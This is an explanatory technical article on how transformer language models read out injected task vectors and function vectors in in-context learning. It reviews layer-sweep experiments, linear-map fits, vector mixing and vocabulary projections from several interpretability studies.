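# How the later layers of a language model turn an injected task vector into an answer

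## What a task vector is and what reading it out would mean

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a capable model continues with "Rome". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from two pairs that the relation is country to capital, then apply it to the new input, "Italy", which is called the query.

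*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that much of this process passes through a single vector inside the model. Both groups took a vector from a model that was processing examples and put it into the same model while it processed a query without examples. The model then often performed the task. A vector with this effect is called a task vector. (Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name from earlier work, where it means a direction in a model's weights.) Neither paper explained how the layers above the point of injection turn that vector and the word "Italy" into "Rome".

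### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Most research on task vectors describes what happens to these vectors in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position starts from the embedding of its token, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is

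$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_k a_{\ell k} + m_\ell ,$$

where $a_{\ell k}$ is the output of attention head $k$ and $m_\ell$ the output of the layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. Since layers only add, whatever enters the stream at layer 9 is still there at layer 20 unless some component in between cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the head's output at position $i$ in a form that amounts to

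$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines these weights, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once they are fixed. The sum runs over $j \le i$, so a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

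The MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the stream after that layer's heads have written to it, here simply $h$, and computes

$$m = W_{out}\, g(W_{in} h) = \sum_u g(k_u \cdot h)\, w_u .$$

Each row $k_u$ of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern in $h$. When that pattern is present, neuron $u$ has a large activation and the MLP adds a large multiple of $w_u$ to the stream. Because $g$ is nonlinear, the response to two patterns together can differ from the sum of the responses to each alone.

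After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final state $h_L$ into logits $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$, one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a state by a measure of its size. If we treat that scale as constant, the logits split into separate contributions from every head and every MLP, because $h_L$ is a sum of their outputs. The split is an approximation because the scale depends on the whole state.

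The same last step gives a tool for looking inside the model early. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by writing the final logits as a function of $h_\ell$ plus all later updates and then setting those updates to zero. If the lens ranks "Rome" first at layer 20, the stream at that layer already favours "Rome" in the coordinates that the unembedding uses. If it does not, the model may not have found the answer yet, or may hold it in other coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from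 the model's own by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Their tuned lens removes much of this error by first passing the state through an affine map $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, which they train for each layer to match the final logits. Applying the unembedding to a task vector by itself, with no query in it, is a different measurement, called the vocabulary projection.

### Obtaining and injecting the vector

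Hendel and colleagues wanted a vector that represented the task but contained nothing about the query. They read the model's state at the final arrow of the prompt, which can attend to the query as well as to the examples, so they ended the prompt with a dummy query. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", for example, "Plum" is the dummy, and the state at the last arrow after layer $L'$ becomes the task vector $\theta$. In a second run, the model processes only "Corn →". The experimenters replace the arrow's state at layer $L'$ with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers run. The correct output is "Yellow". They choose $L'$ by accuracy on a development set. Blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy worked poorly.

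The dummy query could still leave traces in $\theta$. To see how much it mattered, Hendel and colleagues produced 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors formed one distinct cluster per task. Other researchers average such traces away. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* describes the usual method as taking the mean of the residual stream at the arrow tokens over many prompts.

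Todd and colleagues built their vector from attention heads, since heads are what can carry information from the examples to the last position. For each head they recorded the mean output at the last token over 100 prompts for a task $t$, each with ten examples. Call this mean $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k}$. Then they shuffled the answers within prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any rule, and ran the model again while replacing one head's output with its mean from the intact prompts. The resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

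$$\mathrm{CIE}_{\ell k} = p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a_{\ell k} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k}\big) - p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\big).$$

Averaging this effect over tasks and prompts gave a ranking of heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the top ten; in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they kept 100. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set they kept, the function vector for task $t$ is

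$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,k)\in\mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k} .$$

The heads are the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the last token's state, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, usually about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

Researchers have kept the distinction between replacing and adding. The baselines in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) still replace the state with Hendel's vector and add Todd's. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) write both as addition, so that replacing the state $h$ becomes adding $h_{\mathrm{ICL}} - h$, where $h_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is the state from the prompt with examples. This added term changes with the query because $h$ does, whereas Todd's $v_t$ is the same for every query.

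Yang and colleagues also train task vectors directly instead of extracting them. They add a vector to a hidden state and use gradient descent to adjust it so as to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. These learned vectors often produce more accurate answers than extracted ones. They are weaker evidence about in-context learning, because gradient descent may find a way of producing the answer that the model never uses when it works from examples.

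### The learning step and the application step

Hendel and colleagues interpret their two runs as two halves of one computation. With $T([S,x])$ for the model's output on demonstrations $S$ followed by query $x$, they propose that

$$T([S,x]) = f\big(x;\ \mathcal{A}(S)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a learning step, in which the layers up to $L'$ compress the demonstrations into $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$. In the application step $f$, the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to $x$ without going back to $S$. In ordinary machine learning, training similarly picks $\theta$ for a linear classifier of the form $\theta \cdot x$, but here the model picks $\theta$ within a single forward pass.

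Attention gives every layer access to both $S$ and $x$, so a real model does not have to follow this division. The second run enforces it by leaving $S$ out. Hendel and colleagues also ran a test with $S$ left in, where they gave the model examples of one task and injected the vector of another. With examples of "next letter" and a vector for "to uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter in 77% of cases, so the injected vector mostly overrode the examples, at least in that setting.

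The readout is the work that $f$ does, and none of this explains how $f$ works. Hendel and colleagues list among their limitations that they do not show how the transformer forms the vector or uses it. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector triggers a procedure instead of performing the task directly, which describes the kind of thing $f$ is but does not specify the procedure. Two years later, Yang and colleagues still described how the model uses the vector as the central question that most studies had left open.

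### Bringing the query to the vector

In the prompt "Italy →", the vector is injected at the arrow, one position after "Italy". The MLPs at the arrow can combine the two only if an attention head has copied information about Italy to that position. With Hendel's method, this has to happen after layer $L'$, because replacing the arrow's state erases any information copied there earlier. If no later head copied information about the country, the model would give the same answer for every country. Todd's method preserves the information already at the arrow, so attention heads may have done some of the copying before the vector is injected.

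Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an injection at the arrow does not change the states at the earlier word "Italy" in any layer. Those states may still contain the answer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the state at a subject such as "Miles Davis" accumulates facts, including his instrument and birthplace, in the first half of the network, before the model decodes the one that the prompt calls for. If the state at "Italy" holds "Rome" in the same way, the readout may amount to selecting it.

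The vector can affect computation only at the arrow and at any tokens generated after it. It can reach the unembedding directly through the residual stream. It can change where attention heads at the arrow attend, through their QK circuits, or pass through their OV circuits when the arrow attends to itself. It can also change which neurons are active in the MLPs at the arrow.

### Three candidate readouts

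Let $z(x)$ be the logits for query $x$ without the vector, $z(x;\theta)$ the logits with it, and $\Delta(x,\theta)$ the difference between them. The simplest candidate is a constant shift:

$$\Delta(x,\theta) = c(\theta) \quad \text{for every query } x.$$

The shift in a word's logit is the same for every query, though it may differ from word to word. If the vector reached the output of the final layer unchanged, the shifts would be roughly $c(\theta) = W_U\theta$.

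The same shift in the logits can produce the right answer to different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bare prompt "Italy →" gives "Italy" a logit of 9, "Rome" 6 and "Paris" 3, while "France →" gives "France" 9, "Paris" 6 and "Rome" 3. A shift that adds 5 to every capital city puts "Rome" on top in the first case and "Paris" in the second. The vector supplies only the category, because the query had already ranked the capitals before the shift was added.

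A constant shift of the logits cannot reorder two words in opposite directions on different queries. If a bare model prefers to repeat its input, ranking "big" above "small" after "big" and "small" above "big" after "small", no constant shift produces both antonyms. Todd and colleagues make a related argument about word embeddings: an offset that led from "big" to "small" and also from "small" back to "big" would have to be zero. This rules out a fixed step between embeddings, but a constant shift of the logits can still produce both antonyms if the bare model already ranks the opposite above the query word.

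A more flexible candidate is a linear map of the query that differs from task to task:

$$z(x;\theta) \approx W_U\,(W_t\, s_x + b_t),$$

where $s_x$ is the state at the query word in some middle layer, and the final normalisation is left aside. Hernandez and colleagues tested maps of this kind on 47 relations. They estimated $W_t$ from eight examples as the average Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's final state with respect to $s_x$, and multiplied it by a constant to correct for its underestimating the size of changes. In GPT-J the map's top token matched the model's for over 60% of subjects in almost half of the relations. Simply adding a fixed vector to $s_x$ did worse, so the matrix was needed. For relations such as company to CEO the map deviated from the model, which suggests a nonlinear computation. Their prompts expressed the relation in words and examples, with no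 injected vector. The result therefore makes a linear map a plausible form for $f$ without showing that a task vector sets one up.

If the matrix were the same with and without the vector, only $b_t$ would change, and the vector would shift the output by the same amount for every query. The matrix therefore has to depend on the vector, which addition alone cannot achieve. In a purely linear network, $M(h+\theta) = Mh + M\theta$, and the second term does not depend on the query. The network needs an operation that multiplies or gates, which a single neuron can provide. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1.5 might receive 1 from a "capital of" direction in the vector and 1 from an "Italy" direction in the residual stream. It activates only when it receives both, so it can write "Rome" only for that combination of task and country. Attention weights can gate in a similar way, by determining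 how much of the query's state reaches the arrow.

The remaining candidate is a nonlinear computation that the vector selects,

$$z(x;\theta) = F(s_x,\theta),$$

where no single matrix fits all the queries of a task. A model might, for instance, look up each company's CEO separately, with no common geometry between companies and their heads. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a small, concrete case of $F$, in which a late MLP predicts the next state of a sequence from a task vector and the current state. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) likewise treats MLPs as decoders that apply an inferred function to a new query. What separates this candidate from a linear map is whether a matrix that fits some of a task's queries also predicts the answers to the rest.

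### Linear in the vector, independent of the query

Studies of the readout often report that it is "linear", which can mean either of two things. An effect is linear in the vector if, for a given query, doubling the vector doubles the effect and the effects of two vectors add up, so that $\Delta(x,\theta) = M(x)\,\theta$. An effect is independent of the query if $\Delta(x,\theta) = c(\theta)$. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a head attends to the arrow with a weight of 0.8 on one query and 0.2 on another, and the vector does not change these weights. The head then passes the vector on linearly, but in different amounts for the two queries. An effect that levels off as the vector grows can still be identical for every query.

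Yang and colleagues fit one matrix $W_{TV}$ such that the change in the final hidden state is approximately $W_{TV}\theta$ on all prompts. A close fit would support both a constant shift across prompts and linearity, while a poor fit could come from the failure of either. They tested this on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". With only two possible answers, a vector that raises both labels can leave the choice to the model's existing reading of the review, as the shift towards capital cities did above. In a task with nearly 200 capitals to choose from, the model's existing ranking has to separate many more candidates.

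An exactly constant shift is an idealisation. The final normalisation divides by a scale that varies with the query, so even a vector that reached that step unchanged would move the logits a little more on some queries than on others. The definition also assumes that the experimenter adds the vector. If the experimenter instead replaces the hidden state $h$ at the arrow with $\theta$, the change is $\theta - h$, which differs between queries even before any later layer acts.

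## Injecting the vector at different depths

Injecting the vector at different layers can show how much processing the later layers do to turn it into an answer. If they only carry the vector to the unembedding, injecting it near the end of the network should work as well as injecting it in the middle. If they have to process it first, accuracy should drop once too few layers remain.

### The first layer sweeps

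Hendel and colleagues ran this experiment on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Their 18 tasks all had one-token answers and covered letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. They extracted and replaced the arrow's state at each layer in turn and measured accuracy. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. The peak layer was similar in LLaMA 7B (32 layers) and LLaMA 30B (60 layers). At the best layer, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while bare queries reached only 10–20%.

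Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. LLaMA 13B gave the right capital for 84% of countries with the injected vector, 86% with examples and 17% with neither. GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 100% of the time with the vector and 86% with examples. On English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B was right 26% of the time with the vector and 76% with examples.

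Replacing the arrow's state also erases its information about the query, so accuracy has to fall when the injection is in the last layers, however the model reads out the answer. If the dummy query is "Plum", a state injected after the last attention heads would presumably give "Purple" every time, even when the real query is corn. Accuracy is low in early layers because the model has to process the examples before the arrow's state can contain the task. Accuracy therefore peaks at a depth where the state already contains the task and later heads can still add information about the query. We can infer little from this peak about how the model combines the two.

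### Injecting one task against examples of another

In the conflicting-task test, the examples stay in the prompt and the injected vector comes from a different task. The uppercase vector mostly overrode examples of "next letter", and Hendel and colleagues also tried two other pairs. With examples of "last item in the list" and a vector for "first item", the model gave the first item in 78% of cases. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. Without the injection, it followed the examples at least 92% of the time in all three settings.

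The result for lists is weaker evidence than it looks. LLaMA 7B gives the first item 87% of the time with no examples and no vector, so an injection that only cancelled the influence of the examples could have a similar effect. In the other two pairs, the vector had to supply the task, because LLaMA 7B never produced uppercase letters or "-ing" forms from a bare query. Attention heads above the injection could still attend to the examples, but the output mostly followed the vector, so those heads must take rather little information about the task from the examples.

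### The fall in late layers

Todd and colleagues ran a sweep that is easier to interpret, because they added the same function vector at each layer in turn and left the information about the query in place. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding the mean of GPT-J's whole hidden state, without selecting heads, reached only 9.5%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, but removing that filter changed the GPT-J results little. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

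The vector worked well when injected at early and middle layers but stopped working at later ones. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, accuracy dropped around layers 20–25. In Llama 2 70B, it dropped after layer 48 of 80, and more abruptly than in smaller models. In GPT-J, accuracy varied less with injection depth on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, such as picking an animal from a list of words.

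Todd and colleagues inferred from this drop that the vector triggers nonlinear computation. They argue that if the vector acted linearly, the residual stream would carry its effect equally well from any layer, including the last ones. The near-zero effect in late layers would mean that components in the middle of the network carry out the task once the vector activates them.

The argument rules out a readout in which the vector reaches the unembedding unchanged, but it does not rule out linear processing along the way. Suppose that each later layer $j$ only multiplied the stream by a fixed matrix $A_j$ and added the result. A vector $v_t$ added after layer $\ell$ would then change the final state by

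$$\Delta h_L = (I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_{\ell+1})\,v_t .$$

A vector injected at layer 25 skips the matrices of all earlier layers. If layers 15 to 20 are the ones that turn the vector towards the names of capital cities, the late injection fails even though every step is linear.

The length of the vector may also matter because, as Yang and colleagues point out, hidden states differ greatly in scale between layers, so a vector of fixed length can be a large change at one depth and a small one at another. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried multiples of the vector from 0.5 to 5 at each layer, using 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best layers were still early, at about layers 2 to 8 in networks of 32 or 42 layers, so a short vector is probably not the only reason late injections fail.

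This sweep differs from the earlier one. Nadaf extracts a new vector at each layer, as the mean state on prompts with examples minus the mean on prompts without them. The test prompts also name the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector has less information to add. Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model), so the vectors mostly improved performance on tasks the models could already partly do from the prompt alone.

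Vectors that steer a model towards a single concept follow a different pattern. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a logit-lens measure predicts the best layer for such vectors, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. According to the paper, this is because the steering direction has to favour the target word when multiplied by the unembedding. A concept vector can promote the same few words on every prompt, whereas a vector for capitals has to lead to a different city for each country. Todd and colleagues similarly contrast their vectors with the word-vector arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues described in 2023, which works best in late layers and has almost no effect in early ones.

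### Vectors trained for each layer

The drop at late layers could also come from the extracted vectors rather than from the layers themselves. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a separate vector for each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, training adjusted the 4,096 numbers in each vector and left the model's weights fixed. For antonyms, they trained on 240 words, used 160 more to decide when to stop training, and tested on another 400. They tested capitals on 97 countries that were absent from the training set, so the vector could not simply have stored their capitals.

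The experiments cover seven datasets. Three are the word tasks of capitals, antonyms and capitalising a first letter. The other four are classification tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC), and two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE). At a middle layer, the learned vectors were far more accurate than both kinds of extracted vector in all five models for which Yang and colleagues give the comparison:

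| Model | Layer | Replaced hidden state | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 | 27.7% | 41.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 42.6% | 19.5% | 78.7% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vectors were even more accurate than a prompt with eight examples, which reached slightly under 80%. They beat the extracted vectors at the middle layer, which may not be the best layer for an extracted vector, and at every other layer as well. Part of this advantage comes from the data, since gradient descent can use hundreds of labelled pairs to adjust the vector directly for accuracy, while the extracted vectors come from prompts with eight examples each.

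Learned vectors also work when injected at tokens other than the last. When Yang and colleagues trained and injected one at the fourth token of the prompt, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 78.4%, compared with less than 3% for either extracted vector. From that position, the vector can influence the answer only if attention heads at later tokens pick up its effects.

In late layers, the accuracy of learned vectors declines but stays well above that of extracted ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no critical depth beyond which the model cannot use an injected vector. How much this shows about the readout depends on the tasks, because the layer sweep averages over all seven datasets, and the four classification tasks have only two, two, three and six possible answers. If the classes were balanced, a vector that always produced one fixed label per task would score about 21% on this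 average, even though it got every capital and antonym wrong. A late vector can do better by making all the labels more likely, so that the model's reading of the text determines which one it outputs.

A vector learned at layer 24 differs from one learned at layer 8, so its success shows only that some vector works at that depth. Late layers may not be able to use the vector that middle layers use. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues found that vectors injected early start to move the hidden states towards the task's labels only several layers later, while vectors injected late do so immediately. The change comes between layers 18 and 20, which is also where the hidden states begin to align with the labels when the model works from examples.

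Learned vectors depend heavily on the labels of their task. The SNLI vector got 46% on RTE, which shares the labels "true" and "false", but at most 1.3% on each of the other five datasets. This result alone does not show that the vector only makes its labels more likely, because a vector that encoded a rule for comparing sentences, independent of the answer words, would also fail on films and capitals.

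### Fitting a linear map from the vector to the final state

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that, at either depth, the layers after injection act on the vector almost like a single matrix, and that early and late vectors differ mainly in how much this matrix rotates them. They test this only on SST-2, although they report accuracy on seven datasets.

The procedure starts from the vector $\theta_\ell$ that they trained on SST-2 for layer $\ell$. They make perturbed copies by adding Gaussian noise,

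$$\theta_{\ell,i} = \theta_\ell + \lambda_i \epsilon_i ,$$

with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the noise is half as long as $\theta_\ell$. They inject the copies into film-review prompts and record how much each one changes the final hidden state compared with a run that has no vector. Then they fit the matrix $W$ that best predicts these changes, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big\lVert W\theta_{\ell,i} - \big(h_{L,i}' - h_{L,i}\big) \big\rVert^2$$

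with a small penalty on large weights. Here $h_{L,i}$ is the final state for review $i$ without the vector and $h_{L,i}'$ the final state with it.

The noise is necessary because the exact vector would be the same input for every review. The best fit would then be

$$W = \frac{n}{k + n\lVert\theta_\ell\rVert^2}\;\bar b\,\theta_\ell^{\top},$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews, $k$ the strength of the penalty and $\bar b$ the average change in the final state. This matrix has rank 1. It measures how much an input overlaps with $\theta_\ell$ and outputs that multiple of $\bar b$, so any vector reconstructed from it would be $\theta_\ell$ again, up to scale.

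To check $W$, they build a new vector from it. Let $u_{+}$ and $u_{-}$ be the rows of the unembedding for "positive" and "negative". If $W$ is right, and leaving the final normalisation aside, a vector $\theta$ raises the sum of the two logits by $(u_{+}+u_{-})^\top W\theta$. Among vectors of a given length, the one that raises it most is parallel to

$$\hat\theta_\ell \propto W^\top (u_{+}+u_{-}).$$

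Yang and colleagues scaled this proxy vector to the length of $\theta_\ell$ and injected it into the real model. The proxy was about as accurate as the learned vector at all but a few layers. The results were similar in seven other models.

They also fit a matrix that maps the whole hidden state at layer $\ell$, query included, after the vector is added, to the final hidden state. On a separate set of reviews, applying this matrix before the unembedding gave more accurate labels than applying the unembedding directly. The method resembles the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues. To the extent that such a linear map reproduces the model, the vector's contribution is the same for every review.

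### Rotation and stretch

Every square matrix $W$ has a polar decomposition $W = Q\Sigma$. The factor $\Sigma$ stretches its input by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and $Q$ is orthogonal, so it changes directions without changing lengths. Yang and colleagues call $Q$ the rotation and applied it alone to the learned vectors. This brought the vectors much closer to the unembedding directions of "positive" and "negative". The effect was largest for vectors from early layers, which decode to task-related words only after the rotation.

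The cosine similarity between $\theta_\ell$ and $Q\theta_\ell$ rises with depth, so the rotation shrinks and the transformation becomes mainly a stretch. On this account, an early vector points in a direction that has little meaning under the unembedding, and the following layers turn it towards the labels. A late vector already points there, so the remaining layers mostly change its length. This would also explain why a vector extracted for use in middle layers fails when injected late, when too few layers remain to turn it.

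The decomposition is no extra evidence for linearity, because it exists for any fitted matrix, however poor the fit. The rotation fades as the injection moves later partly because of residual connections. With no layers left after the injection, the true map is the identity, which involves no rotation, and with few layers left it will usually be close to the identity. The two factors also do not fully separate direction from length, because the stretch can turn a vector too. For example, a stretch by 3 along one axis and by 1 along the other takes $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, which turns it by about 27 degrees.

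### What a fit around one vector can show

The proxy contains no information about any particular review and is built only to raise both label logits together. If it is nearly as accurate as the learned vector on SST-2, then raising those logits is probably most of what a vector needs to do in this task. The test does not show that the later layers are linear, because they process the proxy with all their nonlinearities in place. Any smooth function has a gradient, so a vector that follows the gradient of the two label logits can also work in a nonlinear network.

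The data also cover a narrow range of vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, adding random noise half as long as $\theta_\ell$ typically changes the component along $\theta_\ell$ by less than 1%. The experiment therefore compares injecting no vector with injecting the full vector plus noise almost perpendicular to it. It doesn't test whether half of $\theta_\ell$ has half the effect, or whether the same $W$ predicts the effect of a vector for another task.

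The fit also doesn't test whether the vector has the same effect on every query. It assumes so, because $W$ receives only the vector as input. If the vector changed the final state differently for favourable and hostile reviews, $W$ would predict an average of the two changes, and the difference would end up in the error term. The size of that error across queries would measure query dependence more directly than the accuracy of the proxy does.

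Sample size is another problem. Yang and colleagues fit $W$ on the prompts they used to train the SST-2 vector, which number at most 1,000. If each prompt gets one perturbed copy, as in their equations, the number of observations is well below the matrix's 4,096 input dimensions, so some matrix will fit them exactly even if the network is strongly nonlinear. The noise is also spread thinly over all these dimensions, while every copy contains all of $\theta_\ell$. They calculate that the variation along $\theta_\ell$ is about $4d$ times that in any other direction, where $d$ is the dimension, or about 16,000 times in Llama 3.1 8B. The proxy may therefore still depend heavily on $\theta_\ell$ itself, which the noise was meant to prevent.

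They support the method with a theorem that bounds the difference between the effects of the original and the reconstructed vector. It defines the true map as the linearised network and treats the nonlinear remainder as bounded noise with mean zero, so linearity is an assumption of the theorem and not its conclusion. It also requires

$$n \ge C_0\, d \log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

observations, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C_0$ an unspecified constant. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 49,000 times $C_0$. Even that many would not be enough to make the bound useful, because its denominator contains the factor

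$$\frac{1}{4d} - C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d/\delta)}{n}},$$

with another unspecified constant $C_2$, and this becomes positive only when $n$ is of the order of $d^2\log d$. As an empirical check, Yang and colleagues compared the error that $W$ predicts for each of 32 injection layers with the accuracy of the proxy there. The correlation was −0.49. The predicted error thus goes with lower accuracy, as it should, but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between layers.

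### Mixing two task vectors

Combining vectors from two tasks tests linearity in the vector over a wider range than small perturbations do. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that prompts with examples of several tasks lead a model to give substantial probability to the answers of more than one of them. To see whether vectors alone could reproduce this, they extracted a vector for each task from Llama 3 8B and injected the mixture

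$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

in place of the hidden state, using 100 queries for each value of $\lambda$. In one experiment, the query was a pair of operands and the tasks were to copy the first or to copy the second. In the other, the tasks were to translate a number into German or into Italian.

The mixtures gave probability to both answers. For the translation tasks, irrelevant outputs together took a large share of the probability, but the German and Italian words were still the two most likely outputs in most cases. The injected mixtures produced more irrelevant output than prompts with mixed examples did, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less linearly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing vectors is enough to produce both answers but does not fully explain how the model handles mixed examples.

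The curved response to $\lambda$ is not evidence against a linear readout, because the softmax stands between logits and probabilities. If the logits depend linearly on the vector for a given query, those of the mixture are

$$z(x;\theta_\lambda) = \lambda\, z(x;\theta_1) + (1-\lambda)\, z(x;\theta_2).$$

Suppose the German word is 6 logits ahead of the Italian one with the German vector and 6 behind with the Italian vector. With a linear readout, they are level at $\lambda = 0.5$. At 0.6 the German word is 1.2 logits ahead and has 77% of their combined probability, and at 0.75 it has 95%. Its share therefore follows a steep S-curve even though the logits change linearly. A linear readout can also produce irrelevant output. If each vector gives its own answer a logit of 10, the other task's answer 0 and some third word 6, an equal mixture gives both answers 5 and the third word 6, so the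 third word ranks first. Plotting logits instead of probabilities would test linearity more directly, but even perfectly linear logits would not show whether the readout depends on the query.

Some sums of vectors produce one new answer instead of two competing ones. Yang and colleagues added a learned vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum turned "actor" into "actrice", and it was much more accurate on such pairs than the model was when given examples. Using lists of countries, Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's function vectors for "capital of the first country" and "copy the last country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first country". The result should give the capital of the last country, and did in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted for that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt.

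Simple addition of logits can explain this only with further assumptions. For a list that begins with Italy and ends with France, the vector for the first country's capital adds more to the logit of "Rome" than to that of "Paris". "Paris" can end up with the higher logit only if subtracting the vector for copying "Italy" also lowers "Rome", or if adding the vector for copying "France" also raises "Paris". Todd and colleagues suggest instead that the model has separate mechanisms for selecting a word and for transforming it, and that the combined vector triggers one of each. The same recipe does not work for all tasks, and gave the antonym of the last word in only 7% of cases, compared with 25% when the model was given ten examples.

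## What the vector shows when projected onto the vocabulary

The vocabulary projection shows which words a task vector would promote if the later layers passed it on unchanged. It treats the vector $v$ as the model's final hidden state and computes

$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(v)\big).$$

If $v$ reached the last layer unchanged, the tokens most probable under $D(v)$ would be the ones whose logits it raised most, whatever the query. A vector for capitals that worked this way should project to the names of capital cities.

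Normalisation gives $v$ and $2v$ the same result, so the projection shows the vector's direction but not its strength, which could matter. Researchers also tend to list only the top tokens, which can miss a vector that helps by lowering wrong answers. In the earlier invented example, the bare prompt "Italy →" gave "Italy" a logit of 9 and "Rome" 6. Lowering every country name by 5 puts "Rome" first, just as raising every capital does, but a vector that lowers country names need not have any capitals among its top tokens.

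### Words for the task and words for the answer

Hendel and colleagues projected the task vectors for four tasks, one from each of their categories, in three models. In LLaMA 13B, some of the top tokens describe the task. For translating French into English, the top ten tokens include "English" and "equivalent", and "translate" ranks sixteenth. For "previous letter", "alphabet" and "preceding" rank fourth and fifth. None of these words appears in the prompts, so Hendel and colleagues take them as evidence that the vector carries information about the meaning of the task.

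If so, they are also evidence against the vector directly promoting the answers, because "alphabet" is never a correct answer when the task is to name the preceding letter. For the country-to-capital task, LLaMA 13B's list begins with "Paris", "its", "capital" and "central", and "London" is tenth. If the later layers passed this vector on unchanged, it would raise the score of "its" more than that of "London", even when the query is the United Kingdom.

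The lists vary between models much more than the accuracy does. The table sets the first four tokens beside the accuracy that each model reached with the injected vector:

| Task | Model | First tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | LLaMA 13B | Paris, its, capital, central | 84% |
| | GPT-J | London, Paris, New, West | 72% |
| | Pythia 12B | the, in, a, C | 58% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | LLaMA 13B | cin, thats, gram, Lorenzo | 96% |
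| | GPT-J | getting, storing, working, moving | 88% |
| | Pythia 12B | in, t, m, r | 86% |
| French to English | LLaMA 13B | Mason, gram, immer, Santi | 54% |
| | GPT-J | other, name, the, true | 66% |
| | Pythia 12B | in, and, m, d | 68% |

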